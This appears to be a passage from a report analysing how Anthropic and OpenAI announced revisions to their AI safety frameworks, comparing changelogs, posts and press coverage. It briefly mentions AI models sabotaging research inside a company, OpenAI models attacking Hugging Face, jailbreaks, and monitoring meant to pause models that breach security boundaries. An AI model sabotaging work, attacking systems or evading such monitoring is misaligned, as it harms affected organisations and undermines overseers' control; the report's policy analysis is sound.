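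In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new one, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It also defined "sophisticated" insiders as those who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

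| Who might steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process them | In scope | In scope |
| An employee who has access or can request it | In scope | Out of scope |
| An employee working for a foreign state | Unclear: the footnote excludes only the "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |

The change in the last row is arguably a clarification, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The change in the middle row weakens the standard, because Anthropic may now meet it with security that an ordinary engineer with access could defeat.

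On its web page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The notice was otherwise good. It identified the footnote, quoted the old exclusion beside the new one and referred readers to the changelog, and Anthropic also published a redline. But neither the notice nor the changelog includes the definition of "sophisticated". Someone reading only those would probably picture a trained spy, when the word now covers anyone who can ask for access. The edit was minor in that it affected one footnote, but outsiders can't judge whether its effect is minor without knowing how many employees have access.

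Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. ASL-3 applies to models that cross either of two thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. For weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger is large numbers of people getting access to an unrestricted model. It said a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is a more likely cause of this than theft, which few employees would be capable of anyway. For automated AI research, it argued that the danger is the AI system itself sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't generally depend on anyone stealing the weights.

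Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on 23 May, the day after Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights". If the phrase includes every system that lets staff work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could protect itself well against criminal gangs, which remain in scope, without protecting itself against its own employees, because hackers typically get in by taking over an employee's account.

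He disputed both stated reasons. He argued that criminals or competitors might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who want it for weapons. A stolen model that can do research could also speed up the work of a less careful developer. He added that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including some that would be much more capable than the model that first triggered it.

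Greenblatt's argument about AI research is stronger than Anthropic's. Version 2.1 requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft, once a model can automate the work of a junior researcher. If theft hardly matters at that threshold, Anthropic had little reason to require the standard there. The dispute over weapons is closer, and Greenblatt had some sympathy with Anthropic's view.

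Greenblatt also objected to the timing, because Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before announcing that it had met it. He suspected that the security Anthropic had ready would have failed the old standard, and that the company might have been in breach of its own policy until it changed the footnote. But he also listed ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout. It might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up, or it might have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the revision. Anthropic could have dealt with a shortfall without rewriting the policy. Version 2.1 allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and required Anthropic to delete the weights if those measures were inadequate.

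In the notice for version 2.2, Anthropic did not say whether it had met the old standard. A sentence on this would have helped, and Anthropic had addressed compliance before. When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late and said that the new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so readers could see the breach and the looser rule together.

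Someone replied to Greenblatt that a late change need not be suspicious, because a company understands a risk better as it gets closer and may honestly conclude that it set the bar too high. Greenblatt partly agreed, but answered that the public needs time to respond before a weakened rule applies, and that a company that weakens a rule at the last minute should at least explain the timing. In its changelog, Anthropic explained why the exclusion is acceptable but not why it was added in May. The policy required Anthropic to publish a revision before it took effect but set no minimum interval, so eight days broke no rule. The person who replied to Greenblatt suggested that developers set a period for public comment, and said that even a short one would be useful.

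Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its requirements, the same word Obsolete had used. The word fits this revision even less well, because Anthropic announced the revision in three places. Greenblatt also praised Anthropic for publishing its changes with explanations, said that most competitors had worse policies, and did not think that weaker security for Opus 4 was a serious danger in itself.

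### What OpenAI announced in April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, with Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI described the revision in an announcement post and in a list of twelve "key changes" at the back of the new document. In the post, it called the changes "targeted improvements" and used headings such as "Sharper capability categories" and "Clarified capability levels". Each notice covers losses that the other omits or describes less clearly.

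| Subject | Announcement post | Changelog |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk | Announced, under "Sharper capability categories" | Announced |
| Nuclear and radiological risks move to a list for further research | On the new list, with no mention of a move | Announced |
| OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Announced, with the conditions | Described as "maintaining responsible safeguards" |
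| OpenAI gives safety drills lower priority | Not mentioned | Announced |
| Most fine-tuned, distilled and quantised versions of less capable models need no additional safety measures | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The removal of persuasion drew the most attention. The framework had covered the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for example in an election. In version 2, OpenAI limited the framework to severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria and said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

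Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, for Fortune magazine, that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them. OpenAI's post doesn't say this directly. Readers have to infer from "handled outside the Preparedness Framework" that OpenAI has replaced a test before release with rules and monitoring after it. The post does say that persuasion has left the framework, so the change wasn't silent.

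Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that it ignored people who are especially easy to influence, such as children. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, defended it, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Both sides could argue about the decision itself because OpenAI had announced it.

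People can miss even an announced change. In August 2026, sixteen months after the revision, the trade news report *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) still listed "harmful persuasion" among the risks that the framework covers.

Unusually, the post describes the clause about rivals better than the changelog does. OpenAI may "adjust" the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The post includes all of these conditions, but in the changelog OpenAI wrote only that it would "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and outline how it would maintain "responsible safeguards".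 Readers could not tell from that line that OpenAI had allowed itself to require weaker safeguards. Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.1 and described it more plainly, though only in a footnote, which said that it might "lower the Required Safeguards".

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the "race to the bottom" was speeding up, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. The conditions address part of this criticism, since they would not let OpenAI match a rival that had no safeguards at all. But OpenAI itself would judge whether most of them had been met. Press coverage also made the rule look simpler than it was. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but did not list the conditions.

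### The footnote on fine-tuned models

OpenAI left its rule for new versions of existing models out of both notices. Developers often make these versions by fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected data), distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI says that if the original model was below the High threshold, versions made in these ways "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new version is significantly more capable.

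The footnote does not make clear whether "safety measures" includes tests, but the list it is attached to suggests that it does. That list sets out which releases OpenAI's framework covers, and it includes incremental updates and distilled models only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The framework requires tests only for covered models, so OpenAI can release a routine update without those tests.

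Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the omission within a day. According to Goldman and Kahn, he criticised OpenAI because the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see the update, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work and was not strictly required.

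His criticism could apply to the footnote, which concerns fine-tuned models that OpenAI releases, or to the passage on how OpenAI tests a model. A developer can fine-tune a copy of a model for a dangerous task and test the copy to find out what a determined attacker could make the model do. In version 2, OpenAI says that its tests should approximate what such an attacker could achieve, but gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI may skip that step for a model whose weights it keeps to itself. In the changelog, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but does not mention fine-tuning or say that the duty to do it has become narrower.

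The footnote can reasonably be defended, because quantising a model rarely makes it more dangerous and testing every small variant would take up time that staff could spend on new models. OpenAI also kept a rule that the framework applies when it starts to let customers fine-tune a model. But the exception is weak, because OpenAI may skip tests unless it already has reason to suspect that a new version has become more capable, and tests are the main way to discover this.

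Two sentences in the changelog could have told readers about the footnote and the narrower use of fine-tuning in tests. OpenAI introduced its list with "Key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete. Anthropic had promised to record "any differences" between versions. Goldman and Kahn report no reply from OpenAI to Adler.

The question of which models a framework covers came up in practice the same week, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

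### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in 2026

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of the two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

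On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it described further changes to its practice and said it was revising the framework. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, much of which dated back to 2023, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* said more mildly that the company was "looking to evolve" it.

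The changes to practice were substantial, and most made OpenAI stricter. They followed an incident in July in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

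But OpenAI announced these controls in blog posts rather than in the framework, so it could relax them without revising the framework. The published text also doesn't make clear how the new controls relate to the rule on halting development. Some work on Astra continued in August because it met the stricter requirements. OpenAI may have thought that the rule did not yet apply, since its assessment was preliminary, or that the stricter requirements were the Critical standard that version 2 had left unspecified.

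Readers also had more documents to follow by then. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a warning that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as saying it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It is not clear whether that meant the rewritten Preparedness Framework or another document.

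On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its approach again in a long post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI had announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework three months earlier, but version 3 does not appear to have been out by then, so there was no changelog to compare with the post.

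In the November post, OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework. Under version 2, the committee reviews the test results of every covered model before release. The "may" could be a casual summary of the same procedure, or it could mean that the committee now sees only some decisions. Readers can't tell which, because the post has no earlier version to compare it with and version 3 hasn't been published. When version 3 appears, the committee's role and the rule on halting development are the first passages to check against the old text.

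### Evidence of intent

None of these records shows why a developer wrote its notice as it did. OpenAI's changelog would have been the same whether the people who wrote it wanted to hide the footnote on fine-tuned models or thought it too trivial to list. Finding out which would require earlier drafts of the changelog or their messages.

The eight days between Anthropic's revision and its announcement are weaker evidence than they seem, because they fit two explanations. The company may have found that it could not meet its own standard, or its engineers may have studied the standard closely for the first time because they were about to apply it, and honestly decided that part of it was pointless. The date Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 would help show which is right, as would its security assessment from before 14 May. Greenblatt had neither, and said that outsiders had to take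 Anthropic's compliance largely on trust.

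## Case study of an announced reversal and how different readers took it

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework as version 3.0 and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic announced the change the same day and explained its reasons at length, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a long post. Readers still disagreed about what Anthropic had given up, partly because they had understood the old promise differently.

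### The old promise, its exception and the new text

Anthropic had described its framework as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund read this as implying that Anthropic would pause development and deployment whenever the safeguards for the next level were not ready.

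In 2023 the promise had an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in a footnote to the second version of its policy, so that it could lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that if it did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

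Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix requires Anthropic to delay in two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

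The table compares the two policies in cases where Anthropic's safeguards fall short of what the situation calls for.

| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead | It must pause. | It must delay while it believes it has a significant lead. |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | It must pause. | It must delay until it matches them. |
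| A rival is close behind, and Anthropic can't tell how good its safeguards are | It must pause. | It may continue. |
| A rival has passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards and continue. | It may continue. |
| The model crosses a weapons threshold but isn't "highly capable" | It must pause, unless a rival triggers the exception. | It has no stated duty to delay. |

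If a rival has already gone ahead without equivalent safeguards, the two policies lead to nearly the same result. They differ most when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, because the old policy required it to pause in that case and the new one allows it to continue. This will come up often, since Anthropic writes in the appendix that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. The other large difference is that neither duty to delay would apply to a model that could help people build a biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI research much.

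### What Anthropic announced

In its announcement post, Anthropic said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy and add measures for transparency and accountability. It then wrote more than a thousand words about the policy's history. It credited the old versions with pushing it to build stronger safeguards and encouraging other companies to adopt frameworks. It also admitted that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly and that one company might not be able to meet the highest safety levels alone.

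The post described the new policy only after that. It listed three "key elements": separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models. The last two are additions. The first contains the change to the old promise, but Anthropic described it as a separation of two sets of measures, and the post never uses the word "pause" or mentions the duties to delay. The closest it came was a sentence about "more realistic unilateral commitments". A careful reader could work out from this that some commitments had become weaker, but not which ones. By Zhu's definitions, the loss of the pause commitment was partially announced.

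Anthropic was more direct in the introduction to the policy itself, which calls the approach a change and says the previous policy had committed Anthropic to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overstates the old promise, because the old policy's exception depended on what other developers did.

Anthropic promises in the same document to record the differences between versions in the changelog, so the full list should have been there. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and the other linking to the post. A few paragraphs earlier, the entry for version 2.0 refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Someone who read the whole changelog would see that Anthropic affirmed this commitment in 2024 and would find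 no entry withdrawing it.

Anthropic's policy page links to redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not to one for 3.0. So much of the policy was rewritten in 3.0 that a redline would have marked almost every line and might not have helped much. A table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been more useful, but the post, the changelog and the policy page don't have one.

The post also left out some smaller losses. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that its newest model did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly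 difficult". Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement, and the post doesn't mention this. Readers still get some of this analysis, because Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risks for that model anyway and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground. The post also doesn't mention that the framework no longer covered nuclear and radiological risks. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain this change in the policy either.

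### How readers took it

Headline writers had room for only one fact, and they picked the one missing from Anthropic's post. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the direction of the change and a fair short version of the motive. But someone who read only that line might think Anthropic had relaxed safeguards already in use, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any of them. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, is too strong if taken literally, because Anthropic kept two duties to delay and remained free to pause voluntarily.

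Other readers felt misled about the old policy. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was more binding than it was, and they agree that many readers took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. These readers had missed an exception in a footnote, but it is hard to blame them, since Anthropic's own summaries of the promise left it out.

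The criticism continued. About eight months later, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. He wrote that the policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" (reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). This is accurate about the default, since the old policy required Anthropic to act alone and the new one mostly doesn't. But it leaves out the old policy's exception, which applied if something specific happened.

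Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view and became more positive after studying the text. They objected that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They softened their view for three reasons. They valued the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They thought the exception had made every old commitment conditional in principle. And they preferred an honest change to either pausing and falling behind or keeping the promise and then invoking the exception. Keeping the promise would also have given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a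 pause.

Williams and Freund were right that the old promise was conditional, but this doesn't make the loss small, because a duty with an exception still binds a company until the exception applies. They make much the same point when they write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and now starts from a lower one. They were also less worried because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. That was a forecast, and readers who thought a pause was likely had more to lose. Finally, they prefer a company that openly drops a promise and explains why, but this is a better defence of Karnofsky's post than of the announcement.

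Karnofsky wrote in that post, as Williams and Freund quote it, that the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was "the biggest change of RSP v3". He conceded with the word "implied" that readers had some basis for expecting a pause, though some of them think the word still understates how firm the commitment was. His sentence is also the clearest evidence against the announcement, because he led the rewrite and Anthropic did not list what he considered the biggest change among its three key elements.

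These readings come from people who cared enough about the policy to write about it, and most of them knew it well. Nobody gave the announcement to a sample of ordinary readers and asked whether Anthropic still had to pause. The readings show that people could understand the change in several ways, but not how common each understanding was or how many readers didn't notice the change.

### Substantive changes called minor in version 3.1

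Anthropic published version 3.1 on 2 April and described it on its policy page as two "minor updates", neither of which would "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company again called the changes mostly clarifications but added that one "involves some substantive changes". The two notices don't strictly contradict each other, because a change can be substantive without being significant. But only readers who opened the changelog would know that Anthropic thought the substance had changed at all.

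Version 3.1 changed the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines which models are "highly capable" and so when the duties to delay can apply. Anthropic explained on the policy page that the old wording could be read as a doubling of either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. It meant the first. The second is easier to reach, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The change is more than a clarification, because a model that only doubled productivity would have crossed the threshold on one reasonable reading of version 3.0 but doesn't cross it in version 3.1.

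The new definition of doubling is demanding because it requires as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year when developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of about 81 times in a year (9 × 9), not 18.

Version 3.1 also replaced the baseline for measuring progress, which had been the years 2018 to 2024, with Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would be without much help from AI. If progress would have sped up anyway, this makes the threshold harder to cross. But Anthropic also made it easier to cross by adding a second test, which a model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

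The other update on the policy page said that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. This really was a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 prevented Anthropic from pausing. The policy now says Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so, which creates no duty. But this was the first notice about version 3 to mention pausing. Someone who read only these notices would have learned that Anthropic may pause, but not that it used to promise to.

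Two other edits are harder to find. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to give feedback on each Risk Report. In version 3.1, Anthropic promises only to ask for internal feedback, not necessarily from separate reviewers. The changelog describes this as a change to "how we use internal feedback", without saying whether the requirement became stricter or looser, and the policy page doesn't mention it.

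The second edit concerns internal models. Anthropic used to cover them in a Risk Report if they posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It now compares them with any model in an earlier report. Anthropic can therefore omit an internal model that is riskier than any public one from the next report if an earlier report covered an equally risky internal model. Neither notice mentions this.

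### A threshold that moved both ways in version 3.3

The whole note for version 3.2, from 29 April, is one sentence that plainly describes the powers Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

The note for version 3.3, from 26 May, is vaguer. Anthropic writes that it has revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers learn which threshold changed and roughly why, but not whether a model would now cross it sooner or later. To find out, they have to compare the definition in version 3.1 with the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which lists no further change to the threshold.

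| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It can "significantly help" people who want such a weapon. | It can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment. | Looser |
| What kind of help counts | Help to create or obtain a weapon | Help to develop a new one | Looser |
| How bad the weapon could be | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Stricter |
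| What the comparison is | Not stated | What a team could do with the best AI models of 2023 | Stricter |

A model that helps a team of experts work much faster on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but leaves them still needing a top specialist, crosses only the old threshold. A model that replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, crosses only the new one. Which of these comes first depends on how models develop, so the revision can't be called simply a weakening or a strengthening. Under Zhu's rule, the revision would be coded as a weakening and flagged as mixed.

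Anthropic could have told readers in two sentences that a model must now do more to cross the threshold, but that the weapon need not be as destructive. The omission had little immediate effect, because Anthropic's own plan for models that cross this threshold mainly extends existing protections to more kinds of use. But the threshold also marks where Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs much stronger security, and other companies and governments might use the definition.

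The same note says that Anthropic "refines" its approach to updates between Risk Reports. Anthropic used to publish an analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Now it has to do so only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. This avoids repetition, but readers can't tell from "refines" that Anthropic now has to publish fewer updates.

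By version 3.4, Anthropic had also narrowed which internal models belong in a Risk Report. A model now has to pose unusual risks of misalignment or of automating research, and weapons risks no longer count. One could defend this change, since outsiders can't use an internal model unless they steal it, but Anthropic didn't mention it in any of the notes up to version 3.4.

### The clearest entry, in version 3.4

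Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its changelog entry lists five changes, and the second shows that Anthropic can describe a loss of access well. Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. In the entry, Anthropic gives the old and new rules, makes clear who loses access, and explains that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

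The policy relies on staff who have seen the complete report to object if the public version hides too much. Fewer people can now do that, and Anthropic chooses who they are. Two hundred is still a large group, but the entry would have been better if it had mentioned this consequence.

The first change was again to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress was still much faster than it would be without AI tools. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate without AI and the fastest long-run rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Anything that meets this definition also meets the April one, but not the reverse, so the threshold is now harder to cross. Anthropic does not say this outright, but the example makes it clear. Anthropic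 also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model has or hasn't reached it.

In one of the other three entries, Anthropic said it must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report and noted that its previous report already did so, which separates the new duty from its existing practice. In another, it explained that it may leave out events from the 30 days before a report comes out because last-minute additions made thorough reports harder to write. The last entry "clarifies" that different outside reviewers can each review part of a report. That word is too mild, because the earlier text referred to sharing the report with one or more reviewers, and a reader could reasonably have expected each of them to see all of it. Now no single reviewer needs to.

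The July change soon mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold "has already been crossed". But according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by mid-July. When a result is this close, readers need to know which definition a verdict is based on.

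### The summary in the August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section of about two pages near the beginning on changes to the policy since the previous report. Its five headings are the research threshold, the weapons threshold, coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review. Anthropic chose to include this section, since the policy requires Risk Reports to cover changes to Anthropic's safeguards and its Roadmap but not changes to the policy itself.

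It is a good place for such a summary because readers learn that a threshold has changed before they read whether a model has crossed it. The section also groups the changes by subject, so readers don't have to piece them together from several changelog entries. But the headings have the same weakness as the note for version 3.3. They describe both thresholds as "updated", so someone who reads only the contents page can't tell which way the thresholds changed.

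Anthropic keeps an even better record of the goals in its Roadmap, which are not binding. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), along with the goal's status and removal date. One goal listed there was to build an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own safeguards that worked at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Readers can see the wording from February, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026, and judge whether the result matches the goal. Anthropic made no comparable entry for the pause commitment, though readers can still find it in old versions of the policy.

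### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its approach to a new group of readers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, dated 26 October. Nearly a third of its 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, including the risk that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and protect them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety, and he concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. That is close to the position in version 3.0, which readers reach sooner in the prospectus than in the February announcement.

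Anthropic amended the prospectus twice in the next two weeks, and Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, compares the wording. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

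This was a change in Anthropic's situation, not its policy, and was arguably more important than any of the edits since February. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the 9 November system card for its newest model, Anthropic said that the model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about expected progress, but someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where the company stood.

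On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its framework, the day before its stock market listing. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, labels the article as AI-written and bases this claim on the headline and opening of a Financial Times story. The article is therefore weak evidence for which part Anthropic activated.

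The policy doesn't make clear which duties had begun. Once Anthropic meets the research threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects and test its models systematically for misalignment. The duties to delay and to get an outside review depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", but Anthropic's finding was about its rate of progress, not any one model. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications". A notice listing the duties that had begun would have made this clear.

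The finding gives some support to the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty about thresholds. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could declare a threshold met without automatically having to stop work, and it declared one met based on forecasts, before it had observed the acceleration in current models. But it made the declaration in a share prospectus, where it had other reasons to be frank about risks.

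Version 3.4 appears to have still been in force on 12 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on the first amendment, says Anthropic was considering a revision to preserve human control over the development of its models.

Anthropic then did delay a model. At the end of November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described voluntary steps the company had taken in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

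Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even when Anthropic was promising one, so the delay counts against their forecast. But the delay doesn't restore the promise, because Anthropic is free to end the delay at any time. Anthropic also presented the delay as voluntary, so readers can't tell whether it thought either duty in the appendix applied.

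## What model cards, release notes and usage policies tell readers about changes

Zhu audited only safety frameworks, but many more people depend on model cards, release notes and usage policies. Surveys of these documents mostly measure what developers disclose at one point in time, so the best evidence on how developers announce changes comes from individual cases.

### Surveys of what developers disclose

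Mitchell and colleagues' original template for model cards had a field for how a version differs from earlier ones, but later surveys have mostly looked at other parts of the cards. In a 2024 paper analyzing about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

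*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards for completeness in 11 categories. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 60% covered uses the model isn't meant for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far people can understand why the model produces its answers. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found a similar imbalance, with developers writing mostly about capabilities and reliability and neglecting subjects such as fairness and users' autonomy.

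None of the 11 categories in the *Atlas* covers changes since the last version, so a card could get a good rating for its limitations section just after the developer had deleted the most serious limitation from it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes treating system cards as living documents that record updates and the hazards fixed in each release, much like software changelogs. It doesn't measure how many developers already keep such records.

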